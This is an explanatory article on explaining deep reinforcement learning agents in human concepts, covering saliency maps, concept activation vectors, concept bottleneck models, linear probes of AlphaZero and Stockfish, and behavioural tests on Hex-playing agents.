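# Explaining deep reinforcement learning agents in human concepts

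## The vocabulary gap between agents and their users

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn it reward. Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network to choose the actions. This approach has produced very strong players of chess, Go and video games, but they choose their moves through long computations on numbers that mean nothing to the agents' users. Some researchers try to explain such agents in terms people already use, like "passed pawn" in chess or "skull on the left" in a video game.

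In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player controls Panama Joe, who has to fetch a key on the first screen. An agent climbs down to the lowest platform, goes left, jumps over a skull and reaches the key. A user who has never played asks why it did not just keep walking left. Researchers call this alternative the foil. Anyone who knows the game can explain that touching the skull kills Joe, but getting that answer from the agent is much harder.

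### States, actions, rewards and policies

A state is the situation the agent faces at one moment: here, what is on the screen. An action is one of the moves open to it, such as left, right or jump. The reward is a number that the environment hands back, for instance points for picking up the key. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and training changes the policy so that total reward goes up. Rewards that come later usually count for less. The value function gives the total that the agent can expect from a state if it goes on following its policy $\pi$:

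$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots\right]$$

Here $r_1, r_2, \dots$ are the future rewards and $\gamma$ is a discount factor slightly below 1. Jumping over a skull gives the agent no immediate reward, but it is worthwhile because the states on the far side, close to the key, have a high value.

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, used a fairly typical network for playing from the screen. Their program turns each frame grey, halves its resolution, crops it to 80 by 80 pixels and scales each pixel's brightness to between 0 and 1, so the network receives 6,400 numbers. These pass through four convolutional layers, each of which slides small 3-by-3 filters across its input and outputs a high number wherever a patch matches a filter's pattern. A layer's outputs are called its activations, and the fourth layer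 has 800 of them. The next layer, with 256 units, also carries information over from earlier frames, since one still frame does not show which way a ball is moving. The final layer has one unit for each action and one that estimates value. A function called softmax turns the outputs of the action units into probabilities. Montezuma's Revenge was not among the six games in the study, but a network of this design could take its screen as input.

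AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess by playing against itself, receives the board as a stack of 119 grids of 8 by 8 squares (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*). Twelve grids for each of the last eight positions mark where the pieces stand, and others record information such as castling rights. Twenty blocks of layers transform this stack, and each block outputs 16,384 activations. Two final parts of the network then compute a probability for every move and the expected result of the game, and a search through possible continuations uses both.

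Training adjusts the connection strengths in these networks until the agent plays well, but it does not require any single activation to represent a skull or a passed pawn.

### What a heat map leaves out

The saliency map, a heat map laid over the screen, is one of the most common tools for explaining agents that play from pixels. Greydanus and colleagues make theirs by blurring a small region around a point $(i,j)$ of the frame, running the network again and measuring how much its output has moved:

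$$S(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\lVert \pi_u(I) - \pi_u(I') \right\rVert^2$$

Here $I$ is the sequence of frames, $I'$ is the same sequence with the current frame blurred at that point, and $\pi_u$ is the vector of action scores before softmax. They repeat this across the frame and colour the places where $S$ is large.

The maps can be informative. Greydanus and colleagues watched their Pong agent play and thought it was luring its opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aiming high. The maps showed that just before the winning shot, the network's output depended on little besides the agent's own paddle, and not on the ball. They concluded that the agent was playing a fixed series of moves against a fully predictable opponent. They also added "hint pixels" at the top of the frame that encoded a strong player's move, and they report that the maps helped non-experts notice when an agent relied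 on these pixels.

Suppose the map for the frame before Joe's jump highlights the skull. The user learns that blurring the skull changes the network's output, but not what the skull does. The formula squares the change and sums it over all actions, so a bright patch does not show whether the skull made "left" more or less likely. The map also covers only one frame, while the question is about what would happen after a step to the left. Agents that compute one value per action add another ambiguity. Huber, Limmer and André (2021) point out in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* that each value combines how good the state is with how good the action is.

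People fill these gaps with untested explanations. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) collected 46 claims about agents' behaviour that were based on saliency maps, from 11 papers, and found that only three came with any additional or more direct experimental evidence. Atrey and colleagues then tested some claims of this kind by altering the games. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, agents are often said to learn to aim at a tunnel through the wall. If they do, the bright patch on the map should follow the tunnel when the experimenter shifts the bricks sideways. Instead, the patch faded when the bricks moved left and grew stronger when they moved right. In Amidar, a game like Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as bright on the map as the player's own figure. Altering the score harmed the agent's play to different degrees, but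 the maps stayed nearly the same. These tests covered only one kind of agent and two games, so they don't show that saliency maps usually mislead, but they do show that a map alone cannot establish why an agent acts. The paper recommends using the maps to find hypotheses, which then have to be tested.

### Vocabulary mismatch

Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Gap*, from whose work the skull example comes, call the underlying problem *vocabulary mismatch*: the system computes over pixels or the contents of the game's memory, and the user thinks in skulls, ladders and keys. The system could replay the foil and let the user watch Joe die. That takes effort to follow, and the viewer may still not see which feature of the scene was to blame. One death is also poor evidence for a rule. Sreedharan and Kambhampati, in *Leveraging PDDL to Make Inscrutable Agents Interpretable*,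 give the full condition for moving left as "not next to skull or has sword", and nobody could work out the part about the sword from a replay in which Joe has none. (On the first screen he cannot get one, so there the shorter rule is enough.)

Turning the agent's computation into symbols does not close the gap either. Programs can invent symbols for a task automatically, but the same task can be described in many different symbols, and the invented ones may not correspond to anything the user recognises. Sreedharan and Kambhampati conclude that people have to supply at least some of the terms. A user's vocabulary is the set of terms in which that user wants the explanation stated.

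A strong agent's network may compute nothing that resembles human concepts. McGrath and colleagues note that people would then struggle to understand even a faithful explanation, one that matches how the agent reached its decision.

### What counts as a concept

In this research, a concept is a function that takes a state and returns a value. McGrath and colleagues write it as $c: \mathbb{R}^{d_0} \to \mathbb{R}$, where $d_0$ is the dimension of the network's input. The simplest concepts are yes-or-no, such as "bishop pair", which equals 1 if the side to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. Others are graded, such as "mobility", which scores how freely one side's pieces can move compared with the other side's. Chess engine developers have long had formulas for mobility.

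Under this definition, whether a chess position contains a bishop pair depends only on the position, even if the agent's network does not represent it. It takes separate evidence to show that a concept holds in a state, that the network's activations reflect it, and that the agent's choice depends on it.

A short program can compute many chess concepts exactly from the board. But nobody has a formula for computing "skull on the left" from pixels, so the usual solution is a concept classifier, a model trained on states that a person or a script has labeled as having or lacking the concept. The classifier makes mistakes, and it learns whatever the labeled examples have in common, which may not be quite what the person meant.

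### Two ideas from image classification

Two methods developed for networks that sort images supplied much of the later work with its tools. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, proposed testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether stripes matter when a trained network labels a picture "zebra". The analyst collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, runs both sets through the network and records the activations at some layer $l$. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets. The direction at right angles to its dividing boundary, pointing toward the striped examples, is the concept vector $v_C^l$. The next step asks how the score for "zebra" changes if the activations for a picture $x$ move slightly in that direction:

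$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v_C^l$$

In this formula, $f_l(x)$ is the activations at layer $l$, and $h_{l,k}$ is the part of the network that turns them into a score for class $k$. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which $S$ is positive, so it uses only the sign of each sensitivity. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021), a paper on adversarial attacks against concept-based explanations, describes a variant that averages the sizes of the sensitivities instead.

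Any set of pictures yields a vector, so a score alone is weak evidence. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times, against different random pictures and keep a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5. Using this test, they rejected a spurious result in which "dotted" appeared important for zebras. The test helps guard against chance results, but not against examples that contain more than the intended concept. For example, when they ranked pictures of stripes by closeness to a vector trained on photographs of "CEO", pinstripes ranked highest.

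They also trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions printed on them, varying how often the caption was wrong, and then tested the networks on pictures without captions to find out how much each relied on the caption. TCAV scores closely matched the results. Fifty people were shown saliency maps for two of these networks and asked whether the picture or the caption mattered more. They were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and were highly confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. The participants saw no TCAV scores, so the study is evidence against the maps but doesn't show that people would read the scores any better.

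TCAV works on an already trained network. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived an older idea, which is to build the concepts into the model. One part, $g$, predicts named concepts from the input, and a second part, $f$, predicts the label from those concepts alone, so the output is $f(g(x))$. To grade arthritis in a knee x-ray, the model first estimates ten features that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint space, and then computes the grade from those estimates. The two parts can be trained separately, one after the other, or jointly. Joint training minimises the label error plus $\lambda$ times the concept error, so with a small $\lambda$ the concept predictions can become less accurate if that improves the label prediction.

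The effect on accuracy depended on the task. On the x-rays, the jointly trained model had a slightly lower error than an ordinary network (0.418 against 0.441 on a four-level scale). On photographs of 200 bird species, where the concepts were 112 attributes such as wing colour, it mislabelled 19.9% of the images, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network. Models trained with the other two schemes mislabelled about 24%.

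A user can change the model's estimate of a concept, which is called a concept intervention. Koh and colleagues simulated an expert who corrects these estimates, and correcting two concepts per x-ray reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With a very small $\lambda$, the same corrections made the predictions slightly worse, because the units no longer matched the concepts they were named after. Replacing the second part of the model with a simpler one also made corrections less effective, although accuracy beforehand was much the same, so good accuracy on the concepts did not guarantee useful interventions.

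Koh and colleagues also trained probes, small models that predict a concept from a network's activations, on the ordinary networks. The probes predicted the concepts less accurately than the bottleneck models did, with an average error of 9% versus 3% on the bird attributes. A network trained without concepts may not represent them in a form that is easy to extract. But *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) reports that the concepts in bottleneck models did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input, so a unit can predict "bone spur" correctly for reasons that have little to do with the spur.

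### Three routes to an explanation

For agents, these ideas have led to three ways of working, and they do not explain the same thing.

Researchers can look for concepts inside a trained network, as McGrath and colleagues did when they probed AlphaZero for a wide range of chess concepts. In Joe's case, probing might show that "skull on the left" is easy to predict from the activations at some layer. This would not show that the jump depended on that information, and McGrath and colleagues say explicitly that their probing measures correlation, not causation.

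The method of Sreedharan and colleagues needs concept classifiers and a model or simulator of the task, but no access to the network's internals. It uses these to build a partial symbolic account of each action's preconditions and costs. The resulting explanation is that moving left failed because "skull not on left" was false. This describes the task, or strictly the agent's model of the task, and would be equally true if the agent had jumped by accident. Sreedharan and Kambhampati borrow a distinction between explaining why a decision is better than the alternative and explaining how the system came to make it, and they claim only that their approach is well suited to the former. The puzzled newcomer probably wants that kind of explanation, but it would not help an engineer who suspects that the agent jumps at anything white.

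A concept-bottleneck policy is trained to make the decision itself explainable. It first predicts concepts such as "skull on the left" and "on a ladder", then chooses its action from those predictions alone. A user can set "skull on the left" to false and see whether Joe now walks. As long as each unit carries only the concept it is named after, the explanation matches how the policy computes its action. However, somebody must label concepts during training, and the vocabulary limits how well the agent can play. If the vocabulary includes skulls but not swords, the policy must treat every skull alike, whether Joe is armed or not. In the other two approaches, a missing term affects only the explanation, and the method of Sreedharan and colleagues can detect the gap because its search runs out of candidate concepts.

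## Finding chess concepts in AlphaZero with linear probes

AlphaZero is a demanding test of whether networks learn human concepts. Researchers had found traces of these concepts in image classifiers and language models, but those networks learn from material that people produced. AlphaZero learned chess without human games, yet with the help of search it plays better than any person. McGrath and colleagues reasoned that if this network contains human concepts, other strong networks probably do too.

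They studied the network alone, with the search switched off. The full program can choose a different move from the one the network rates highest, although training moves the network's move probabilities toward the search's choices. The results therefore describe AlphaZero's initial assessment of a position more than its search.

### Turning chess knowledge into numbers

Training a probe requires the true value of a concept in many thousands of positions, too many to label by hand. McGrath and colleagues took a large share of the labels from version 8 of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines. This version evaluates a position with a human-written formula that combines sub-scores for material, mobility, king safety, threats, passed pawns, space and other features. Each sub-score became a concept, which gave 93 concepts, counting the variants for each side and for the middle game and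 endgame. They chose this old version because others had already described how AlphaZero's play differs from it.

They also programmed 116 concepts of their own, most of them narrower, such as "has a pawn pinned to its king", "can capture the opponent's queen", "number of isolated pawns" and "has a passed pawn". "Mate threat" is true when the opponent could give checkmate in one move if it were their turn.

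The positions came from 100,000 games in ChessBase, an archive of human chess. After removing duplicates, the team sampled 100,000 positions to train the probe for each graded concept, 30,000 to tune it and another 30,000 to test it. For yes-or-no concepts, they took equal numbers of positions with and without the concept. Some concepts are rare, so their training sets were smaller, with as few as 50,363 positions.

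Training the probes on human games keeps the set of positions fixed, so any change in a probe's success must come from the network. AlphaZero's own games change as it improves, so a probe trained on them might do better at a later stage only because the positions had changed.

### Fitting and scoring a probe

For a graded concept, the probe at block $l$ is a weighted sum of that block's 16,384 activations:

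$$g(z^l) = w^\top z^l + b$$

Here $z^l$ is the list of activations, $w$ holds one weight for each and $b$ is a constant. For a yes-or-no concept, the probe passes this sum through the function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, which turns it into a number between 0 and 1, and the answer is "yes" if the number is above one half. The weights are those that minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(g(z^l_n) - c(z^0_n)\right)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_1 + \lambda |b|$$

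where $c(z^0_n)$ is the true value of the concept in position $n$. The first term is the average squared error. The second adds up the absolute sizes of the weights and charges for them at a rate $\lambda$, which forces most weights to exactly zero. The resulting probe is called sparse because it reads only a small fraction of the activations. Without the penalty, a probe with more than 16,000 weights could fit accidents of its training positions. AlphaZero's own connection strengths stay fixed throughout.

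McGrath and colleagues kept the probe simple because a more powerful model might itself compute the concept from whatever information about the piece positions remains in the activations. We would then learn little about AlphaZero from the probe's success.

For graded concepts the score is the coefficient of determination, computed on the test positions:

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_m \left(c_m - g_m\right)^2}{\sum_m \left(c_m - \bar{c}\right)^2}$$

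In this formula, $c_m$ is the true value in test position $m$, $g_m$ is the probe's prediction and $\bar{c}$ is the average true value. Suppose four test positions have mobility scores of 0, 2, 4 and 6, and the probe predicts 1, 2, 3 and 6. Its squared errors add up to 2. Always predicting the average, 3, would give squared errors of 9, 1, 1 and 9, which add up to 20. So $r^2 = 1 - 2/20 = 0.9$. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that does only as well as always predicting the average scores 0.

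For yes-or-no concepts, the score is $s = 2a - 1$, where $a$ is the share of test positions the probe classifies correctly. Half the test positions have the concept, so guessing gives $a = 0.5$ and $s = 0$. A probe that classifies 900 of 1,000 positions correctly has $s = 0.8$.

McGrath and colleagues fitted a new probe for every concept at every block, and repeated this for many copies of the network saved during a million training steps. They plotted the scores for each concept on a grid they call a what-when-where plot, with the block on one axis and the training step on the other.

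### Why a probe can succeed, and the controls

The activations at block 10 contain no information about the position that the input lacks, because the network computes them from the input. Information theory states this as the data processing inequality:

$$I(c; z^0) \geq I(c; z^l)$$

The activations cannot contain more information about the concept than the input does, and they may contain less. So it seems odd that a probe predicts the concept better from block 10's activations than from the board itself.

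A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the numbers it is given, and many concepts are not weighted sums of the input. For example, White's bishop may stand on a1 or b1 and Black's queen on d4 or e4, with the squares between them empty. The bishop attacks the queen from a1 to d4 and from b1 to e4, but not from a1 to e4 or from b1 to d4. The input has a 1 for each occupied square, so a probe on the input needs weights for which $w_{a1} + w_{d4}$ and $w_{b1} + w_{e4}$ are above some threshold, while $w_{a1} + w_{e4}$ and $w_{b1} + w_{d4}$ are below it. No such weights exist, because the first two sums and the last two have the same total.

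A network can solve this problem by having one unit that is active only when the bishop is on a1 and the queen on d4, and another that is active only for b1 and e4. A probe can then get the answer by adding the two units. The network adds no information, but it makes the existing information usable by a weighted sum. McGrath and colleagues compare this to a photograph with scrambled pixels, which contains as much information as the original but is much harder for a person to understand.

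A high score therefore needs to be compared with what a probe could read without AlphaZero's training. The first control probes the raw input. The second replaces the concept with a random number for each position, to check that the probe cannot fit arbitrary targets, and these probes score zero everywhere. The version of the study published in 2022 also uses the untrained network as a baseline. Its first block turns 7,616 input numbers into 16,384 random mixtures of them, and some of these could by luck make a concept easier to read. For many concepts, both the raw input and the untrained network gave low scores, so the later rise reflects what AlphaZero learned.

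### What the probes found

Stockfish's total score, its overall evaluation of a position, was among the most complex concepts on the list. AlphaZero had never learned from Stockfish, but probes using a weighted sum of a small part of its activations after ten blocks predicted this score with an $r^2$ above 0.75 in every network from 64,000 training steps onward. The $r^2$ was very low early in training, began to rise substantially after 16,000 steps and levelled off at about 128,000.

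Many other concepts developed similarly. Their scores stayed low at every depth until around 32,000 training steps. After that, scores rose quickly with depth over the first blocks and typically levelled off by the tenth. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network finishes the relevant computations fairly early, and that later blocks either select moves or compute features outside their list of concepts, which may have no human name. A second training run with a different random start produced similar plots.

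The score for "mate threat" kept rising through the whole network. This concept depends on what the opponent could do next, so the network seems to compute at least one move ahead before any search. The network's design partly explains why scores for threat-related concepts rise gradually. Its 3-by-3 filters pass information only between neighbouring squares, so information about a bishop on the far side of the board takes several blocks to reach the square it attacks.

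In well-trained networks, the probe scores for threats, imbalance (a bonus for certain combinations of pieces, such as two bishops) and Stockfish's material score peaked at an early block and then fell sharply. The network may use this information for further computation and then discard it, or it may keep it in a form that a linear probe cannot read. The scores cannot distinguish between these explanations. An analyst who examined only the last layer, as is common, would miss these concepts.

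The probes could not recover a few concepts at all, and a disproportionate number of the weak results concerned pawns. For example, the probes did poorly at every block when predicting how many of a side's pawns stand on squares of its bishop's colour. McGrath and colleagues suspect that the weak pawn results reflect a limitation of the probes rather than AlphaZero making little use of pawn structure. There are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces, so information about them is likely to be spread over more activations, and the penalty on weights discourages a probe from using them all.

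### Concepts and the value estimate

McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict the network's estimate $v$ of the game's result, which runs from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, from the concepts alone, without looking at the activations:

$$\hat{v} = \tanh\left(w^\top c + b\right)$$

Here $c$ is a list of concept values, and tanh maps the sum into the range of $v$. They fitted one such model to each saved network, so the weights show how the concepts' relation to the estimate changed during training.

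The first model used only the differences in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. After 128,000 steps, the weights, measured in pawns, were close to the values beginners learn, which are 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen.

The second model used six of Stockfish's sub-scores: material, imbalance, mobility, king safety, threats and space. Material came first, and king safety, threats and mobility gained substantial weight only at about 32,000 training steps, when probes also began to find many concepts in the activations. In the preprint, material starts to matter at 16,000 steps and space comes late. But in the published version, which averages over three training runs and reports confidence intervals, the weights of material and space are significantly above zero by 2,000 steps. Imbalance has almost no weight in either version, and probes could not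 recover it from the last block.

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the study's authors, reached a similar view before seeing the other results. He studied batches of 100 games between networks saved at different points in training. The network from 32,000 steps won all 100 of its games against the one from 16,000. Kramnik thought the weaker network evaluated material only crudely and lost it in exchanges. He thought the main improvement between 32,000 and 64,000 steps was in king safety. His assessment is useful because it doesn't depend on Stockfish's formulas or the probes. But the models of the value estimate, like the probes, show only correlations.

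### Learning from a probe's mistakes

No probe for a complex concept was perfect. To study the errors, McGrath and colleagues took the probe for Stockfish's total score at block 10 of the fully trained network, ranked the 30,000 test positions by squared error, and examined the worst 0.05%, or about 15 positions. In 12 of these, the probe's score favored White more than Stockfish's did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen.

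They attribute the error to a difference in how the two engines search. When Stockfish reaches the middle of an exchange, it extends its search until the exchange is over, so its evaluation formula can ignore that a queen is about to be captured. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange and rely on the network's estimate at that point, so it is useful for the network to represent that the queen is hanging. The probe, fitted to match Stockfish's evaluation, apparently used this information and overestimated White's position whenever a queen could be captured.

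The team did not test this explanation by changing either engine, and they expect most probe errors to be simple failures of the probe. But they found the pattern in the first combination of concept, block and training step they tried, without adjusting the cutoff.

### Smaller boards

DeepMind's experiment is hard to repeat, since AlphaZero played an estimated 44 million games against itself to reach its peak strength. Hammersborg and Strümke (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, trained much smaller agents on two miniature versions of chess. The agent for the 4 by 5 board played 25,000 games, and the agent for the 6 by 6 board played 200,000.

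No archive of human games exists for such boards, so the researchers generated games by having saved versions of each agent play one another, with some randomness in the choice of moves. For each of four concepts (being in check, having more material, a mate threat and a threat to the opponent's queen), they collected 250,000 positions with the concept and 250,000 without it. Their probes used the same penalty and corrected accuracy as the AlphaZero study, and scored near zero with random labels.

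On the 4-by-5 board, material advantage was the first concept to emerge, followed by the queen threat after about 30 rounds of training and the mate threat after about 50. AlphaZero also learned material before subtler concepts. But the probes found only a weak trace of "in check" at any stage, even though the agent had learned to draw almost every game, which is the result of perfect play on that board. An agent can therefore play very well without representing a basic human concept, at least in a linear form. Hammersborg and Strümke had expected check to be important because it rules out most moves. They suggest that the weak trace is due to the unusual ratio of legal to illegal moves on such a small board, but they did not test this.

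The 6-by-6 agent did learn to represent check. Surprisingly, probes could already detect material advantage and mate threats in its network before training. The authors attribute this to the network's larger size and to its shortcut connections, which carry the input forward past each block. Probing only the trained agent might have made it seem that training produced the representations of material advantage and mate threats.

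### Stockfish's own network

Since version 12, Stockfish has been able to evaluate positions with a small neural network instead of its hand-written formula, and it plays much better with the network. Version 14.1 contains both, which let Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) compare them directly in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*. Unlike AlphaZero's network, Stockfish's is shallow and outputs only an evaluation, not move probabilities. It also learns from a stored collection of positions instead of through self-play, so it falls outside reinforcement learning, but the probes work in the same way.

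The researchers probed the input and the first hidden layer using 100,000 positions generated by Leela Chess Zero, another neural-network engine. Every concept was easier to predict from the hidden layer. The gains differed most between "winnable", which lowers the score of endgames known to be hard to win, and "space", which estimates how many central squares a side controls safely. Accuracy for "winnable" more than quadrupled, while accuracy for "space" barely rose. "Winnable" was also second only to material in how well it accounted for the network's evaluations, while "space" was close to the bottom.

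Even so, the hand-written concepts together explained less than half of the variation in the network's evaluations. The authors looked through positions where the formula and the network favoured different sides, and found that the network was generally better at judging threats that take several moves to carry out, such as forks, mating attacks and pawns about to promote. McGrath and colleagues had linked AlphaZero's ability to look ahead to its training on move probabilities. Stockfish's network does not predict moves, so such training cannot be necessary for recognising these threats.

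### What a probe score depends on

A sparsity penalty can make a linear probe miss information that the network represents. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary set of 64 activations, one for each square, that are active when the opponent's queen can be captured on that square. Because queens are captured more often on some squares than on others, the penalty can lead the probe to read only the likely squares. Its $r^2$ then stays below 1 even though the activations contain all the information. The same problem arose with the difference between the two sides' piece counts, which is an exact weighted sum of the input. The sparse probes could predict it only after training, when the network had gathered it into fewer activations.

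Pálsson and Björnsson, in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (2024), found a similar weakness in linear probes in general. They trained a network to compress a chess position from 768 numbers to 32 and then reconstruct it, which it did almost perfectly. The 32 numbers must have contained nearly everything about the position, including whether White still had a queen. Yet as training went on, a linear probe on those numbers became worse at detecting the queen, while a small neural network used as a probe stayed accurate. Stockfish's network also compresses its information heavily, so linear probes may underestimate what it represents. A more powerful probe may learn the concept on its own, however, and researchers still disagree about how powerful a probe should be.

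The same study also gives a reason to be cautious about high scores. Probes on Stockfish 15.1 predicted the advantage of having a pair of bishops and that of having a pair of knights with nearly equal accuracy. But hiding the bishop-pair advantage from the network during training lowered its playing strength by about 22 Elo points, compared with 10 for the knight pair.

A probe's score also depends on how the concept is defined. Stockfish's formulas reflect one group of programmers' choices, which differ between versions, and no grandmaster would agree with all of them. A concept such as "threats" also combines a fact, that certain pieces are under attack, with a judgement about how serious each attack is. A low score may mean that the network doesn't detect the attacks or that it weighs them differently. In Stockfish's own network, probes for the hand-written version of king safety scored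 low, and the concept contributed much less to the network's evaluations than to the formula's. Yet the network evaluated attacks on the king more realistically than the formula, which often overrated an immediate attack by a rook or queen. Pálsson and Björnsson conclude that the network has found a different and better way to evaluate king safety.

Testing on new positions also won't reveal that a probe detects something correlated with the concept, rather than the concept itself, if the two are correlated in those positions too. No score marks the point at which a network has the concept. McGrath and colleagues trust sharp jumps in $r^2$ during training more than any particular value.

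Finally, probe results depend on the positions used. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested methods that explain a trained model by relating its outputs to concepts labelled in a separate dataset. Different datasets led to very different explanations of the same model, so an explanation may not hold outside the data that produced it. The concepts were also often harder to learn than the categories they were supposed to explain, which casts doubt on whether the explanations are correct. The paper did not study game-playing agents, but the chess studies also used different data: human games for AlphaZero, the agents' own games for the small boards, and another engine's positions for Stockfish. Their scores are therefore not directly comparable, even for a concept with the same name. In Stockfish's network, probes for "winnable" and passed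 pawns were more accurate in positions with few pieces, so a dataset full of endgames would raise the scores for both.

Some of this dependence comes from how the scores are calculated. Suppose a probe's average squared error is 1. If the concept has a variance of 10 in one set of positions, $r^2$ is 0.9. In a set of quiet openings, where the variance is only 2, the same error gives an $r^2$ of 0.5, even though the network hasn't changed.

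Balanced test sets can also make a probe look more reliable than it would be during a game. Suppose that mate threats occur in 5% of ordinary positions, and that a probe is right 95% of the time whether or not there is a threat. It would score 0.9 on a balanced test set. But in 2,000 ordinary positions, it would correctly flag 95 of the 100 threats and raise 95 false alarms among the other 1,900, so half of its warnings would be wrong.

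## Testing whether the agent uses a concept

A successful probe shows that a concept can be decoded from the network's activations, but the agent uses the concept only if its choice of action depends on that information. The probe may have detected something that only correlates with the concept, or information in the network that doesn't affect the agent's actions.

*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) studies a language model trained by reinforcement learning on a board game, and gives an example of a concept that is encoded but not used. The researchers found a direction in the model's middle layers that tracked the turn. Pushing the activations along this direction did not change the model's output, although equally large pushes in random directions disrupted the output. The researchers then took 100 pairs of nearly identical boards with different best moves, ran the model on one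 board, and overwrote its activations at layer 25 of 28 with those from the other. The model chose the other board's best move in 66 of the pairs, compared with 10 when they changed nothing. Activations from an unrelated board moved the answer in only 12 cases, and the same replacement at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect. So the model computed its move from the late layers and did not use the middle-layer direction, even though the turn could be read from it. In chess, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that a network's learned preferences can override its own look-ahead.

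### Why it is hard to change one concept alone

To test whether an agent uses a concept, an experimenter would ideally change only that concept and see whether the agent's choice changes. McGrath and colleagues use a pinned queen to show why chess rarely allows this. Suppose White has a rook on e1, and Black has a queen on e5 and a king on e8, with the rest of the file empty. White can capture the queen. Moving the queen off the file would make "can capture the queen" false, but the rook would then attack the king, making "in check" true. Removing the rook avoids the check but changes the material balance and both sides' mobility. If the agent's preferred move then changes, any of these differences could be the reason.

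Alternatively, one can edit the activations from which the probe predicts the concept, without changing the board. This tests whether the network uses what the probe found. But McGrath and colleagues warn that such an edit may create activations very unlike those the network normally produces, so that the later layers produce meaningless output.

This happens easily, as Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show with a small example. Imagine a layer with only two activations, whose values for natural inputs all lie inside a circle of radius $r$ around zero. One input produces $(r, 0)$ and another produces $(0, r)$. An experimenter who takes the first number from one and the second from the other gets $(r, r)$, whose distance from the centre is

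$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt{2} > r$$

Each number is ordinary, but no natural input produces the combination. Grant and colleagues prove that, for a natural range of almost any shape, enough edits of this kind will produce combinations outside it. They also measured how three common editing methods go outside the range.

Some edits do no harm even though they produce activations that natural inputs would not. If the next layer multiplies the activations $h$ by a matrix $W$, and the edit $v$ satisfies $Wv = 0$, then $W(h+v) = Wh$ and the network computes the same thing. Harmful edits activate pathways that natural inputs leave inactive. The network may then behave as the researcher predicted, but through a mechanism it never uses in normal operation. Grant and colleagues demonstrated this in small networks built for the purpose, so it is unclear how often it happens in game-playing agents.

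### Forced positions in Hex

Behavioural tests avoid the problem because they don't change the network. The experimenter builds situations in which an agent that understands the concept will act differently from one that does not. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) combined such tests with probes to study AlphaZero-style agents that play Hex.

In Hex, two players take turns filling the cells of a hexagonal grid. The study used a 9-by-9 board, on which Black tries to build a chain from top to bottom and White from left to right. The simplest useful pattern players learn is the bridge, two pieces of one colour that can be joined through either of two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one cell, the player fills the other. The study covered seven patterns that help a player connect, including the bridge, and two kinds of cell that are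 not worth filling. One kind, the "dead" cell, cannot affect the result whichever colour fills it.

For the probes, Lovering and colleagues generated 2,500 boards per concept. Some contained the pattern along with random enemy pieces, and the others contained the pattern's pieces scattered across the board. As a control, they applied one fixed shuffle of the cells to every board. A shuffled board contains the same information, but neighbouring cells are no longer neighbours, so the patterns mean nothing in Hex. They subtracted probe accuracy on shuffled boards from accuracy on ordinary ones, so a probe with 95% on ordinary boards and 70% on shuffled ones would score 25 points.

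The behavioural tests used 100 boards per concept, with both players' chains extended to the edges so that the pattern decided the game. In the bridge test, White plays into one of the bridge's two empty cells, and Black must take the other or lose. The threat of losing matters because AlphaZero maximises its chance of winning and has no incentive to win quickly, so a slow win would not show that it had missed the bridge. In one nearly finished position, the agent took more moves than it needed in 49 of 100 continuations.

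By the end of training, the agent could use all seven connecting patterns to win. It did worse with the two kinds of useless cell, which it still played in during about 25% of the tests. These concepts were also harder to detect with probes. However, AlphaZero isn't penalised for a wasted move once the result is settled, so this test can't distinguish an agent that fails to recognise a useless cell from one that has no reason to avoid it.

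The behavioural results started to improve about halfway through training. Lovering and colleagues tested the agent both with its search and with the network's move probabilities alone, and the version with search improved first. The first saved version of the agent to beat its starting score by 5% generally came earlier on the behavioural tests than on the probes, though scores on both levelled off near the end of training. The exceptions were the two ladder patterns, which involve long chains running along an edge and which probes detected easily. The researchers conclude that search discovers the concepts and the network absorbs them later, as it learns to imitate the search. The order is informative, but "discovers" may be too strong, because search can find the right reply to an attack on a bridge by playing out the moves, without representing anything like a bridge.

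Probes detected a pattern best in the last layers when it was already connected to the edges, so that using it would win the game, and in the middle layers when it would help only later in the game. Agents with two and four layers instead of eight showed the same tendency. Lovering and colleagues suggest two explanations, neither of which they tested. Immediately winning patterns may require information from the whole board, and therefore more layers, or they may be represented close to the output because they directly determine the move.

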